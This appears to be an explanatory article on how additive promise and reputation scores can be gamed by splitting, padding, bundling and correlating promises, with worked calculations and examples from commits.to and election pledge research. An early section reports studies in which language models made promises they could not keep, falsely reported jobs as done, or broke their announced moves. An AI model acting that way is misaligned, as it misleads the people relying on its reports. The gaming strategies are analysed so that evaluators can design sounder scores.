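# Splitting, bundling and correlating promises to game additive reputation scores

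## How promise scores work and where they can be gamed

A promise score is a number that sums up an agent's record of kept and broken promises. Lenders, online marketplaces and employers use rough versions. A few people have built explicit ones, in which a user logs each promise with a deadline and a program calculates a reliability percentage. Many of these scores are additive, meaning the evaluator scores each promise separately, then sums or averages the results. An additive score is easy to compute and explain, but it leaves the agent a lot of room to game it, because the agent usually decides what to promise, how to word it and how many promises to split one piece of work into.

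Little research deals directly with promise scores. The closest results come from work on debt ratings, online markets and the theory of scoring forecasts, and they apply only partly.

### Promises, agents and evaluators

The agent is the person, firm or computer program that makes the promise, and the promisee is whoever receives it. The evaluator keeps the record and computes the score, and may be the promisee or an outside party such as a website. A promise is a commitment with a deadline and a test of whether the agent kept it. "I'll send you the edited manual by five on Friday" qualifies, but "I'll improve the manual" doesn't because it has no deadline or test.

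Computer scientists who study agreements between programs use a fuller definition. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) defines a commitment by six items: who makes the promise, to whom, what action, under what condition, within what time window, and what would release the promiser. The release clause matters for scoring because a promise that the promisee has waived is neither kept nor broken. The paper also shows that agents make some promises they already have no way to keep. For example, a chatbot with no scheduling tool may promise to remind the user tomorrow, although it will not run again until the user writes. Four small open-weight language models, tested without tools or any information about their set-up, made promises of this sort or falsely reported the job as done in 45.9% of responses. For a frontier model the figure was 4.4%.

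*Local and Global Trust Based on the Concept of Promises* (Bergstra and Burgess, 2009) links promises to reputation. It defines trust as one agent's expectation that another will keep a promise, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Reputation is a valuation of an agent's past or expected behaviour that one agent passes on to another. A promise score is a reputation in this sense, an estimate that people who have never dealt with the agent can use. Bergstra and Burgess gauge trust separately for each type of promise, so a good record of paying bills does not automatically raise trust in someone's software. They also warn that there is normally too little evidence for a proper reliability estimate, so every such number rests on ad hoc choices.

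*Tempting the Agent* (2026), an economic study of markets for AI agents, notes that a better and more established reputation can attract more demand and raise future revenue. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) list reputation among the things AI agents will need to hand tasks to one another. Some record of whether agents keep their promises is clearly needed. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had nine frontier models announce their moves in simple games, and the models departed from their announcements in about 56.6% of scenarios.

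### Three kinds of score

Let xᵢ be 1 if the agent kept promise number i and 0 if the agent broke it, and let n be the number of promises that have come due. The simplest score is the fraction kept:

F = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n

*Güven*, a system by Kalia, Zhang and Singh that estimates trust from emails and chats, starts from this formula. If a seller deals with a buyer ten times and eight of the dealings succeed from the seller's perspective, the seller's trust in the buyer is 0.8.

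The fraction behaves badly on short records, since one kept promise gives a newcomer 100%. The usual repair mixes in the average of the whole community:

F′ = (K + m·a) / (n + m)

Here K is the number of promises kept, a is the community average, and m is the number of promises that average counts as. With a = 0.9 and m = 10, one kept promise gives a score of 10/11, or about 0.91. A user proposed a correction of this sort in *Meta-commitment*, a thread on a forum for people who track their promises, arguing that a single success should make the reader only slightly more confident. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) uses a similar method in its model of an AI labour market. An agent's public reputation combines its past job scores with a community base rate, and older evidence counts for less.

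A second kind of score, the difficulty-weighted sum, gives more credit for harder promises:

W = w(b₁)·x₁ + w(b₂)·x₂ + … + w(bₙ)·xₙ

The benchmark chance bᵢ is the evaluator's estimate of how likely a typical agent is to keep promise i. The difficulty weight w(bᵢ) is the credit for keeping that promise, and it rises as the benchmark chance falls. Many versions also subtract something for a broken promise. Kalia and colleagues instead tried weights based on a promise's wording. "I will repair the car by Monday" got a weight of 11 and "I can repair the car" got 8, because "will" and a named day sound firmer. These weights track how strongly someone has committed rather than how hard the job is, and they did not significantly improve the system's predictions of the trust that 30 test subjects reported.

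In the third kind the agent attaches a probability pᵢ to each promise, and the evaluator scores that number against the outcome. The Brier score is the squared gap:

B = (pᵢ − xᵢ)²

A lower Brier score is better. An agent that states a 0.9 probability of keeping a promise scores 0.01 if it keeps the promise and 0.81 if it breaks it. The log score uses the logarithm of the probability the agent gave to what happened. Both are proper scoring rules, so an agent gets the best expected score by stating its true belief. Evaluators normally average these scores over many promises, so they are additive too.

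### A deployed score: commits.to

In the summer of 2017, Daniel Reeves, a co-founder of the goal-tracking company Beeminder, began logging every time he told someone "I will", even in remarks as casual as "cool, I'll take a look". He and a few others turned the habit into a small web application, commits.to. A user types a web address containing their name and the promise, and sends it to the promisee. Opening the address creates a record of the promise. According to Beeminder's specification (2017), the record shows when the promise was made, due and fulfilled, and whether it has become moot or impossible.

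The score is the fraction of promises kept, except that a late promise earns partial credit, which falls in steps with lateness. The program adds up the credits and divides by the number of promises, leaving out any that are neither due nor done yet.

| How late | Approximate credit |
|---|---|
| On time | 100% |
| Under a minute | 99.999% |
| Under an hour | 99.9% |
| Under a day | 99% |
| Under a week | 90% |
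| Under 30 days | 50% |
| Under a year | 10% |
| Under ten years | 1% |

In his September 2018 talk *Tracking My Personal Reliability*, Reeves explained that he wanted a single figure that also covered work finished late. He made the credit drop suddenly at each familiar time boundary so that someone who has missed a deadline by an hour still has a reason to finish the same day. The code scores an overdue promise as if the user were completing it now. An abandoned promise therefore loses about a tenth of a credit in its first week and takes years to lose the rest. Averaging also hides differences between records. By the table, someone who delivers ten promises a few days late scores about 90%, and someone who delivers nine on time and never does the tenth drifts towards the same figure.

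The slides for the talk put Reeves at 96.879% on 391 commitments. That count included 11 that were overdue when he wrote the slide (10 by the time he spoke) and excluded 7 that were not yet due. The system had only about ten active users and 1,157 commitments, so it shows how the score works in practice but provides little evidence beyond that. His score had been 99.97% in October 2017, and the specification later puts it at about 94%. He admitted in the talk that the score did not motivate him enough, because each promise hardly moves the total. Breaking one more promise outright would have lowered his score from 96.88% to 96.63%. In an earlier post for Beeminder, he had promised to finish building the system by January and remarked that, with over 100 commitments on record, he would stay above 99% even if he failed. The score gave that promise, which involved months of programming, the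 same weight as a promise to take a look at something.

The designers made little effort to stop cheating. Anyone who opens a promise's page can edit it, including the deadline, and users are trusted not to abuse this. Beeminder's specification proposes later adding a public log in which users must justify each change, so that readers can discount the score of someone who keeps extending deadlines. It also acknowledges that "people can cheat and game this in a million ways anyway". The log would expose a moved deadline, but it would do much less to stop an agent that edits nothing, keeps honest records and chooses its promises to raise its score.

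### Why adding up promises is reasonable

There is a sound argument for additive scores, and it shows what they depend on. Suppose that agents come in two sorts. Reliable agents keep 90% of their promises and unreliable ones keep 45%. An evaluator who does not know which sort it is dealing with starts from some odds and updates them by Bayes' rule, multiplying the odds by the ratio of the two chances at each observation. For a kept promise the ratio is

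0.90 / 0.45 = 2

so every kept promise doubles the odds that the agent is reliable. Ten independent ones multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. An evaluator who began at odds of 1 to 100 would end at about 10 to 1 in the agent's favour. A broken promise multiplies the odds by 0.10/0.55, or about 0.18.

Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition. To base 2, the unit of credit is the bit. A kept promise adds one bit, and a broken one subtracts about 2.46 bits. For an agent with K kept promises and M broken ones,

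log₂(odds now) = log₂(odds at the start) + K − 2.46·M

Under these assumptions, the sum contains everything in the record that bears on whether the agent is reliable. An average contains less because it leaves out the number of promises. Keeping nine promises out of ten gives the same average as keeping ninety out of a hundred, but the sum is about 6.5 bits for the shorter record and about 65 for the longer one.

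The argument depends on two assumptions. The first is that outcomes are independent once we know whether the agent is reliable, which fails when several promises depend on the same event. The second is that every kept promise is equally strong evidence that the agent is reliable, which fails because easy promises are weaker evidence. If reliable agents keep a certain kind of promise 99% of the time and unreliable ones 98%, keeping it multiplies the odds that the agent is reliable by only 1.01. An agent would have to keep about 68 such promises to double those odds.

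### Easy promises and the case for difficulty weights

The fraction of promises kept gives full credit for those 68 easy ones, and real records often ignore difficulty too. Aperjis, Miao and Zeckhauser (2010), in *Variable Temptations and Black Mark Reputations*, observe that repaying a loan counts the same in a credit record whether the terms were easy or harsh. A student who must maintain a minimum grade average to keep a scholarship gets no allowance for hard courses. When they wrote, eBay's summary score showed how many negative ratings a seller had received but not the prices of the items, although a seller might be honest over small sums and cheat on a large one.

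A short calculation shows how strongly a fraction pushes agents towards easy promises. An agent has kept a fraction F of n promises and considers one more, which it would keep with chance q. Its expected fraction afterwards is

(n·F + q) / (n + 1)

which is higher than F only if q is higher than F. An agent that cares only about the number should therefore decline any promise it is less likely to keep than its average promise so far, however much the promisee would gain from the attempt. At Reeves's 96.879%, that rules out everything with less than about a 97% chance. The same arithmetic makes trivial promises attractive: sixteen of them, kept on time, would have lifted him back to 97%.

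Some of this is what the designers of commits.to wanted. Reeves lists "promise less" among the system's lessons and quotes another user, Kim Harrison, who used to agree to things to please people and now pauses before making an empty promise. But the rule that discourages empty promises also discourages people from promising ambitious projects that have a fair chance of failing.

Difficulty weights change the comparison. In one simple version, the agent earns 1 − b for keeping a promise with benchmark chance b and loses b for breaking it. A typical agent then averages zero on every promise, easy or hard. An agent whose own chance is q expects

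q·(1 − b) − (1 − q)·b = q − b

The promise is now worth making whenever the agent is more likely to keep it than a typical agent. Keeping a promise with a benchmark chance of 0.99 adds 0.01 to the score. Keeping one with a benchmark chance of 0.10 adds 0.90, and breaking it subtracts only 0.10.

Failing to keep a hard promise is weaker evidence against an agent. If reliable agents keep such a promise 30% of the time and unreliable agents 10%, a failure multiplies the odds of reliability by 0.7/0.9, or 0.78, compared with 0.18 in the earlier example. This suggests that leniency towards a difficult promise is rational, although Bergstra and Burgess list it among the irrational reasons for weighting some promises differently.

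Difficulty weights require the evaluator to estimate a benchmark chance for every promise, which is much more work than counting. How credit rises with difficulty also determines whether an agent gains by splitting a promise.

### Splitting, bundling, padding and correlated promises

Splitting means replacing one promise with several smaller ones that together amount to it. It can be innocent. For example, Reeves, who had trouble with promises that were vaguer than they looked, recommends promising "a very concrete first step" and then making another promise for the next one.

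Bundling means putting several items into one promise that the evaluator judges as a whole. If the promisee needs every item and the items are independent, the bundle's chance of success is the product of the items' separate chances, so a bundle of three items with a 0.9 chance each has about a 0.73 chance of success.

Padding means adding safe promises to a record so that failures weigh less or credit accumulates. Beeminder's specification comes close to recommending it. A user who is falling short of a pledged number of fulfilled promises each week can promise a friend some to-do items that could be done at any time. It adds that such contrived promises may be cheating if the user's own rule is to log only natural ones.

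Promises are correlated when their outcomes depend on each other, usually through a common cause. An agent that promises ten customers a delivery from the same ship will probably keep all ten promises or break all ten.

To put numbers on these moves, suppose an agent promises to migrate a company's software to a new system by the end of the quarter. The work has three steps: copying the data across without errors, switching the staff over to the new system, and shutting down the old one without losing any function anyone still needs. Each step can succeed only if the one before it has. The evaluator looks at how typical agents have fared with similar projects and gives each step a conditional chance, the chance that the agent completes it given that the earlier steps succeeded.

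| Step | Chance given that earlier steps succeeded | Chance seen from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the data | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Switch the staff over | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Shut down the old system | 0.25 | 0.1 |

The whole migration has a benchmark chance of 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.25, or 10%. A typical agent fails at the first step 20% of the time, completes only the first step 40% of the time, and completes the first two steps but not the third 30% of the time. The agent can offer the migration as one promise with a 10% chance, or as three promises, each with its own deadline. The work and the odds of finishing it are the same either way, but a typical agent ends up with at least one kept promise on its record 80% of the time if it makes three promises, compared with 10% if it makes one.

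## Splitting a hard promise into easier ones

If an evaluator simply counts kept promises, agents have a strong incentive to split their promises. If the migration succeeds, the agent has kept three promises instead of one, and it could as easily have split the work into thirty. Splitting also raises the fraction of promises kept. A typical agent that promises whole migrations keeps 10% of its promises. If it promises each step only after finishing the one before, it makes an average of 2.2 promises per project and keeps 1.3 of them, or 59%.

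Difficulty weights can shrink this advantage, remove it or reverse it, depending on how steeply they rise.

### Three weights for the same migration

Suppose the evaluator sets the credit for each step by the chance that it is kept, given the earlier steps. (Ignoring the earlier steps causes a separate problem with correlated promises.) The table compares three weights, all of which give no credit for a promise that every agent keeps.

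| Promise | Benchmark chance | 1 − b | 1/b − 1 | log₂(1/b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the data | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Switch the staff over | 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Shut down the old system | 0.25 | 0.75 | 3.00 | 2.00 |
| Total for the three promises | | 1.45 | 4.25 | 3.32 |
| One promise for the whole migration | 0.1 | 0.90 | 9.00 | 3.32 |

With the weight 1 − b, an agent that completes the migration earns 0.90 if it made one promise and 1.45 if it made three. A single promise earns at most 1 under this weight, however hard it is, so the agent does better by collecting several medium-sized credits.

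The weight 1/b − 1 works like fair betting odds, where a stake of 1 on a 10% chance wins 9. Credit now rises so steeply with difficulty that an agent loses more than half of what it would have earned by splitting the promise. An agent scored this way would rather merge its promises.

With the weight log₂(1/b), the agent earns 3.32 bits either way.

The same pattern holds for any numbers. Take a project with two steps, where the first has benchmark chance b and the second has chance c once the first has succeeded. The whole project has chance bc. Under the first weight, the gain from splitting is

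[(1 − b) + (1 − c)] − (1 − bc) = (1 − b)(1 − c)

which is positive unless one of the steps is certain. Under the second weight, the loss from splitting is

(1/bc − 1) − [(1/b − 1) + (1/c − 1)] = (1/b − 1)(1/c − 1)

In both cases the difference equals the credit for one step multiplied by the credit for the other. A split therefore changes a lot when both steps are hard, and little when nearly everyone completes one of them. In the migration, separating the last step from the first two adds 0.45 under the first weight, and then separating the first two adds only 0.10.

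The agent can also divide the migration into n equally hard steps, each with a benchmark chance of 0.1 to the power 1/n. Under the weight 1 − b, the total credit is 1.37 for two steps, 1.61 for three and 2.06 for ten, and it never passes 2.30, the natural logarithm of 10. Under the weight 1/b − 1, the total falls from 9 without splitting towards the same 2.30. In general, both totals approach −ln b as n grows, where b is the benchmark chance of the whole promise.

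### Why only a logarithm is neutral

An evaluator who wants splitting to make no difference to an agent that finishes the job needs a weight for which

w(bc) = w(b) + w(c)

for every pair of chances b and c. Together with one mild condition, this requirement forces the logarithm.

To see why, write each chance as a power of one half, b = 2⁻ˣ, so that x is 1 for an even chance, 2 for a quarter and 0 for a certainty. Let g(x) be the credit for a promise with that chance. Multiplying two chances means adding their values of x, so the requirement becomes

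g(x + y) = g(x) + g(y)

Mathematicians call this Cauchy's functional equation. It can be solved in four steps:

1. Setting x and y to 0 gives g(0) = 2·g(0), so g(0) = 0. A promise that is certain to succeed earns nothing.
2. Adding x to itself n times gives g(nx) = n·g(x).
3. Setting x = 1/n in that result gives g(1/n) = g(1)/n. It follows that g(m/n) = (m/n)·g(1) for every fraction m/n.
4. Every other number lies arbitrarily close to fractions. If g is continuous, meaning that it has no jumps, then g(x) = x·g(1) for every x.

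Since x = log₂(1/b), the weight must be

w(b) = k·log₂(1/b)

where k is the credit for a promise with an even chance. Setting k = 1 gives credit in bits.

Without the continuity condition, other solutions exist, but they are so erratic that some harder promises would earn less than easier ones. The definition of a difficulty weight rules that out, so an evaluator who wants neutrality can choose only the weight's unit. The log score for stated probabilities adds up across steps for a similar reason.

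If reliable agents in the earlier calculation never fail and unreliable ones are typical, a kept promise also provides exactly log₂(1/b) bits of evidence that the agent is reliable.

### Credit from projects that fail

Splitting is neutral in this sense only for agents that finish. Most don't, and an agent that has split the work earns credit for the early steps even if the whole migration fails. If broken promises carry no penalty, a typical agent can expect the following under log weights.

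| How far the agent gets | Chance | Bits from one promise | Bits from three promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails at the first step | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Copies the data only | 40% | 0 | 0.32 |
| Also switches the staff over | 30% | 0 | 1.32 |
| Completes the migration | 10% | 3.32 | 3.32 |
| Expected credit | | 0.33 | 0.86 |

Splitting multiplies the expected credit by about 2.6 although the agent does exactly the same work. For a project with two steps, the increase under log weights is

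b(1 − c)·w(b)

This is the chance that the agent completes the first step and fails at the second, multiplied by the credit for the first.

A weight of 1/b − 1 removes this advantage for a typical agent. A single promise then has an expected credit of 0.1 × 9 = 0.9, and three promises have the same total, 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.9. The totals match because a typical agent's expected credit for any one promise is b(1/b − 1) = 1 − b, its chance of breaking it. Adding up the chances of failing at each step gives the chance of failing somewhere in the project, however finely the agent divides it.

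No other weight has this property, apart from multiples of the same one. To show this, let h(b) = b·w(b) be a typical agent's expected credit. Neutrality then requires

h(bc) = h(b) + b·h(c)

The left side stays the same if b and c change places, so h(b) + b·h(c) must equal h(c) + c·h(b). Rearranging gives

h(b)/(1 − b) = h(c)/(1 − c)

for every b and c. The ratio is therefore a constant k, and w(b) = k(1/b − 1). So an evaluator who never charges for failure has to choose. Log weights are neutral for agents that finish, and 1/b − 1 is neutral on average for typical agents, but no useful weight is both.

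### Charging for failure

A charge for broken promises resolves the conflict, at least for typical agents. The evaluator sets the charge L(b) so that a typical agent's expected gain from a promise equals its expected loss:

b·w(b) = (1 − b)·L(b)

which gives

L(b) = b·w(b)/(1 − b)

For log weights, the credits and charges in the migration come out as follows.

| Promise | Bits gained by keeping it | Bits lost by breaking it |
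|---|---|---|
| Copy the data | 0.32 | 1.29 |
| Switch the staff over | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Shut down the old system | 2.00 | 0.67 |
| The whole migration | 3.32 | 0.37 |

A typical agent's expected score from each promise is now zero when it makes the promise, so its expected score from the project is zero however it divides the work. With three promises, it ends at −1.29 bits in 20% of projects, −0.68 in 40%, +0.66 in 30% and +3.32 in 10%, which average to zero.

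The charge for breaking a promise has to depend on the promise's difficulty. If the evaluator fixed it at 0.37 bits, which is right for the undivided migration, an agent that split the work would still expect a net gain of about 0.53 bits. Under the formula, the charge is highest for easy promises, but it never exceeds 1.44 bits, even when success is almost certain.

The evaluator also needs a rule for steps that the agent never reaches. Suppose the agent makes all three promises at the start and then fails to copy the data. If the evaluator scores the other two promises as broken at the rates above, a typical agent that splits the work loses 0.60 bits per project on average. Those rates assume that the earlier steps succeeded, so the evaluator should void the later promises, much as commits.to lets users mark a promise as moot.

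The same formula gives the charges for the other two weights. For 1 − b, the charge is b, as in the scheme described earlier. For 1/b − 1, the charge is 1 regardless of difficulty, like the stake lost in a fair bet.

These charges balance only for an agent whose chances match the benchmark at every step. Suppose a firm succeeds at copying data 95% of the time, at switching staff over an ordinary 50% of the time, and at shutting down the old system only 5% of the time. It completes about 2.4% of migrations, far below the typical 10%, and under log weights with the matching charges it loses 0.28 bits for each migration it promises. If it promises the three steps separately, it roughly breaks even. If it promises only to copy the data and then stops, it gains 0.24 bits per project, or about 24 bits over a hundred projects, without completing any migrations.

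The score is accurate in one sense, because the firm does copy data better than its rivals. Whether the firm deserves the credit depends on how much the customer values a copy of the data.

### When smaller promises help the promisee

A company has good reasons to want smaller promises. With only one promise for the whole migration, it may learn nothing until the end of the quarter. Separate deadlines let it find out early if the copying has failed, while there is still time to hire someone else. It also learns from successes. By the benchmark figures, the chance of a complete migration rises from 10% to 12.5% once the data is across, and to 25% once the staff have switched.

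Splitting also lets the evaluator see which step failed. If a single promise is broken, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent failed at the easy first step or the hard last one, and under log weights it deducts 0.37 bits either way. Separate promises let it deduct 1.29 bits for failing the first step and 0.67 for failing the last.

Reeves gives another reason to split a promise. He advises promising a concrete first step, then promising the next only "if it still makes sense". Work that looked simple may turn out to be badly defined, or the promisee may no longer want it. An agent that promised the whole job must then finish something useless or damage its record, while one that promised a single step can stop after that step without breaking its word.

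But half a migration may be worth nothing to the company. It may even be worse than none, because if staff have switched but the old system still performs some essential function, the company has to pay for both systems. The agent would still hold 1.32 bits of credit for the partial migration.

Urban and Feldman, who founded GovTracker, a British website that followed government promises, wrote *The Future of Promise Tracking* in 2017 as a guide for people building similar sites. If a government promises three million apprenticeships by 2020 and delivers two million, they do not count the promise as complete. Nor would they if it delivered £1 billion of a promised £1.1 billion for local transport.

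That strictness suits the migration better than it suits their own example, because the steps of a migration may have value only together. Two million apprenticeships benefit two million people even if the last million never happen, so three promises of a million each would describe the government's achievement fairly. Splitting is easiest to defend when each piece would be worth having on its own, and the promisee can usually judge that better than the agent. When the pieces have no value alone, the company can still ask for progress reports at each step and have the evaluator score only the final result.

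### What counts as one election pledge

Political scientists have had to decide thousands of times what counts as one promise. *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges* (Thomson, Royed and colleagues, 2017) compared over 20,000 pledges from 57 election campaigns in 12 countries with what governments did afterwards. Parties that took office kept a clear majority of their pledges at least partly, and in some cases well above 80%.

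In an earlier manuscript of the same title, Thomson, Royed and colleagues (2016) give more detail on a slightly smaller set of 18,743 pledges from 54 campaigns. Governing parties at least partly kept 59% of their 8,547 pledges. In Britain, where a single party held power throughout the periods studied, governing parties at least partly kept 86% of their 575 pledges.

They define a pledge as a commitment to "one specific action or outcome" that researchers can later check. The strength of the wording doesn't matter, so "we support" can introduce a pledge, but a firm promise to show respect for families is too vague to count. If several parties make similar pledges at the same election, they count them once in the main analysis. Two pledges are similar if keeping one would at least partly keep the other, as when one party promises to cut a tax from 20% to 15% and another promises 17.5%.

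That rule prevents double counting across parties but does not address a party that splits its own plan. Under the definition, a party that promised the software migration as a single outcome would presumably have made one pledge, and a party that listed the three steps would have made three.

Researchers also disagree about which statements count as pledges. Thomson and colleagues had nine people independently search part of the Canadian Conservatives' 2008 manifesto. Together they found 99 pledges, and the average agreement between pairs of coders was 74%. When seven researchers judged whether governments had kept 40 pledges fully, partly or not at all, the average agreement was 93%. The two tests differ, and in the second everyone worked from the same evidence, but the gap suggests that identifying pledges is harder than judging whether a government kept them.

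Nieminen and Ylisalo (2025), in *Narrow but underdetermined*, studied such disagreements more closely. Two coders classified 486 statements from three Finnish manifestos as narrow pledges, broad pledges or pledges that are difficult to verify. They agreed on 77–79% of all statements, but on only 44% of the fairly small group that at least one of them had called narrow pledges. For example, one party promised to strengthen healthcare by hiring "1,000 new doctors or nurses". One coder took this as a narrow pledge that any mix adding up to 1,000 would satisfy, while the other thought it could mean several different things. The coders were also somewhat more likely to disagree about longer statements, so a party that writes in short, separate sentences may have more of its pledges counted, though Nieminen and Ylisalo do not test this. They see no reason to doubt the main findings of pledge research.

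### More promises, but no measure of splitting

Parties make more promises than they used to. Vestergaard (2025), in *Why all these promises?*, trained a language model on 65,630 hand-coded statements and used it to classify 330,850 statements from manifestos in 11 countries. About one statement in ten contained a commitment in 1984, and about one in five did in 2019. Vestergaard attributes the rise to parties' need for credibility as voters become less loyal. Two results fit that explanation: mainstream parties made a higher share of commitments than niche parties, and all parties committed themselves more on issues they had recently begun to emphasise. However, the share fell as the number of competing parties grew, contrary to Vestergaard's prediction.

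The increase is clear in Canada. The *Trudeau Polimeter* (Université Laval, 2025), which tracks election promises, counts 1,050 promises by Justin Trudeau's Liberals over three terms, compared with 853 by the seven governments between 1993 and 2015. The *Carney Polimeter* (Université Laval, 2026) covers 440 promises from the campaign that followed. After one year, Mark Carney's government had at least partly kept 9% of them, and 62% were still pending.

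Governments that make more promises do not reliably have better records. The table adds two Coalition Avenir Québec (CAQ) governments in Quebec, using figures published in Policy Options. Some totals are calculated from the published counts and percentages.

| Government | Promises | At least partly kept |
|---|---|---|
| Trudeau, 2015–2019 | 353 | 89% |
| Trudeau, 2019–2021 | 343 | 52% |
| Trudeau, 2021–2025 | 354 | 76% |
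| CAQ, 2018–2022 | about 250 | 80% |
| CAQ, 2022 to spring 2026 | about 146 | 65% |

Trudeau made almost the same number of promises for each of his three terms, yet the share kept varied by 37 percentage points. His second term was short and he had no parliamentary majority, which probably mattered far more than how the party divided its plans into promises.

No study appears to have measured deliberate splitting. It would have to group pledges that serve the same plan, check whether parties now divide similar plans more finely, and recalculate the share kept with the pieces joined together. The existing evidence is only indirect. Thomson and colleagues found no robust link between the number of pledges a party made and the share it kept. They also doubt that experienced parties choose pledges by their chance of success. Republican platforms in the United States, for instance, regularly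 promised a constitutional amendment banning abortion, which had very little chance of passing. This suggests that parties don't write manifestos simply to maximise the share they keep, but it is weak evidence about an agent whose income depends on its score.

### Weighting pledges by importance

Most pledge research gives every pledge the same weight. Thomson and colleagues make one adjustment that resembles a correction for difficulty. They exclude promises to keep things as they are from their main statistical models, because governments at least partly kept 89% of these. Removing them from the overall figures lowers the share kept from 59% to 56%.

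Weighting pledges by importance can make a much larger difference. Mellon and colleagues (2021), in *Which Promises Actually Matter?*, used a survey experiment to estimate how central the public considered each promise in the British Conservatives' 2017 manifesto. According to PoliticsHome's report of the results, Theresa May's government delivered 69% of the manifesto if every promise counts equally, but 48% if promises are weighted by importance. It carried out only four of the public's top ten. Dufresne, Fortier-Chouinard and colleagues, in *Weighting Pledge Fulfilment*, also found a drop for the Canadian Liberals' 2021 promises. They measured importance by a public survey and by attention in parliament, the news media and lobbyists' requests.

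Neither result shows that the parties had split anything. Governments may find prominent promises harder to keep because they attract more opposition. Importance weights are also vulnerable to splitting, because they are neutral only if the weights of the pieces add up to the weight of the whole. If survey respondents considered each step of the migration nearly as important as the migration itself, an agent that listed the steps separately would almost triple the project's weight in its score.

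## Padding and bundling: hiding a risky promise among safe ones

An agent can surround a hard promise with easy ones instead of splitting it. The easy promises can be separate entries in the agent's record (padding) or clauses of the same promise (bundling).

### Diluting failures

An agent has kept six of its ten promises, or 60%. If it then makes forty trivial promises, such as acknowledging a message within a day, and keeps them all, its record becomes 46 out of 50, or 92%, although it is no better at the kind of work it failed at.

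An agent that has kept a fraction F of n promises needs

m = n·(t − F) / (1 − t)

more kept promises to reach a target fraction t. Ten take this agent from 60% to 80%, thirty to 90% and 390 to 99%. A demanding target makes padding expensive, but it is just as hard on honest agents, because after a single failure an agent needs 99 kept promises to stand at 99%.

Mixing in the community average, the usual correction for short records, does little to stop padding, because the average counts for less as padding lengthens the record. If the average is 90% and counts as ten promises, the forty trivial promises still raise the agent's score from 75% to 92%.

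### Padding against difficulty weights

Suppose each of the ten original promises has a benchmark chance of one half, and each trivial one 0.99. Under log weights, the original promises are worth 1 bit each and the trivial ones 0.0145 bits. An evaluator could divide the credit an agent has earned by the credit it could have earned. The agent starts at 6/10, and the forty trivial promises raise it only to 6.58/10.58, or 62%. Reaching 92% would take about 2,760 trivial promises. Making that many would deter most people, but not necessarily a program that handles thousands of requests a day.

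A sum is easier to pad than a weighted fraction because it has no denominator. If broken promises cost nothing, a typical agent's expected credit for a promise with chance q is

q·log₂(1/q)

| Chance of keeping the promise | Bits if kept | Expected bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.37 | 1.43 | 0.53 |
| 0.10 | 3.32 | 0.33 |
| 0.01 | 6.64 | 0.07 |

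The slope of this function is −(ln q + 1)/ln 2, which is zero when q is 1/e, or about 0.37. The expected credit peaks there at 1/(e·ln 2), or about 0.53 bits.

A thousand trivial promises, each with a 99% chance of being kept, earn about 14 bits in expectation. An agent that delivers the migration from the earlier example, which had a 10% chance, earns 3.32 bits, about as much as 230 trivial promises. A thousand promises with about a 37% chance earn a typical agent about 530 bits in expectation, so they are better padding unless each takes more than 37 times as much work as a trivial one.

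The matching penalty for failure removes most of this gain. If a typical agent makes a thousand 99% promises and loses 1.44 bits for each one it breaks, its expected net gain is zero. But it has about a 22% chance of breaking seven or fewer, instead of the expected ten, and finishing with more credit than a completed migration would bring. That is more than twice its chance of completing a migration.

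An agent that is slightly better than typical at trivial work doesn't need luck. With a true chance q and a benchmark chance b, its expected score per promise is

w(b)·(q − b) / (1 − b)

If the agent fails once in a thousand times instead of once in a hundred, a thousand trivial promises earn it about 13 bits. Any agent gets the same credit if the evaluator sets the benchmark at 0.99 when typical agents succeed 99.9% of the time. This error of less than one percentage point hardly matters for a single promise, but over a thousand it adds up to almost four migrations' worth of credit.

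### Bundles that forgive one failure

Bundling can hide a failure so that the record shows no broken promise. Suppose an agent promises a software release with ten clauses. Nine are routine, each with a 99% chance of being met, and the tenth, which is the part the customer cares about, has a 30% chance. If the agent and the customer agree that meeting nine of the ten clauses counts as keeping the promise, the agent can miss the tenth and still be recorded as having kept it.

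If the outcomes are independent, the agent meets all nine routine clauses with probability 0.99⁹, or 0.914. It can also pass by missing one routine clause and meeting the hard one, which adds 9 × 0.01 × 0.99⁸ × 0.3, or 0.025. The promise passes about 94% of the time, but the agent meets all ten clauses only 27% of the time. The agent fails the hard clause in 68% of the promises recorded as kept.

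How much credit the agent gets depends on how the evaluator turns ten clause chances into one difficulty weight.

| Basis for the credit | Bits if the promise passes | Expected bits |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the ten clauses' credits | 1.87 | 1.75 |
| Hardest clause | 1.74 | 1.63 |
| Average of the ten clauses' credits | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Average of the ten clauses' chances | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Actual chance of passing | 0.09 | 0.09 |

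Setting the credit by the hardest clause gives the agent 1.74 bits for something it achieves 94% of the time. Its expected score is 1.63 bits, compared with 0.52 if it promised only the hard clause. A penalty for failure barely helps, because the evaluator would calculate it from the hard clause's 30% chance of success instead of the bundle's 94%. The agent would lose 0.74 bits when the bundle fails, which lowers its expected score to 1.58.

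The agent never has to meet the hard clause, so it can do better by choosing one with only a 1% chance of being met. The bundle would still pass 91% of the time, and its credit, which the hardest clause sets, would rise to 6.64 bits.

Averages are much safer here, but still inaccurate. Averaging the credits gives about twice what the bundle deserves, or about five times with the 1% clause. If the customer insists on all ten clauses, the original bundle has a 27% chance of being kept and deserves 1.87 bits, but averaging the chances gives the agent only 0.12 bits. Averaging therefore gives lenient bundles too much credit and strict ones too little, which encourages agents to write lenient ones.

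The reliable way to assess a bundled promise is to estimate the chance that a typical agent would pass its test as written. This is a short calculation if the clauses are independent. Clauses often depend on each other, though, so the evaluator needs either records of similar bundles or a separate verdict on each clause. Separate verdicts allow ordinary padding again, with nine easy entries beside a hard one, but they show when the hard one fails.

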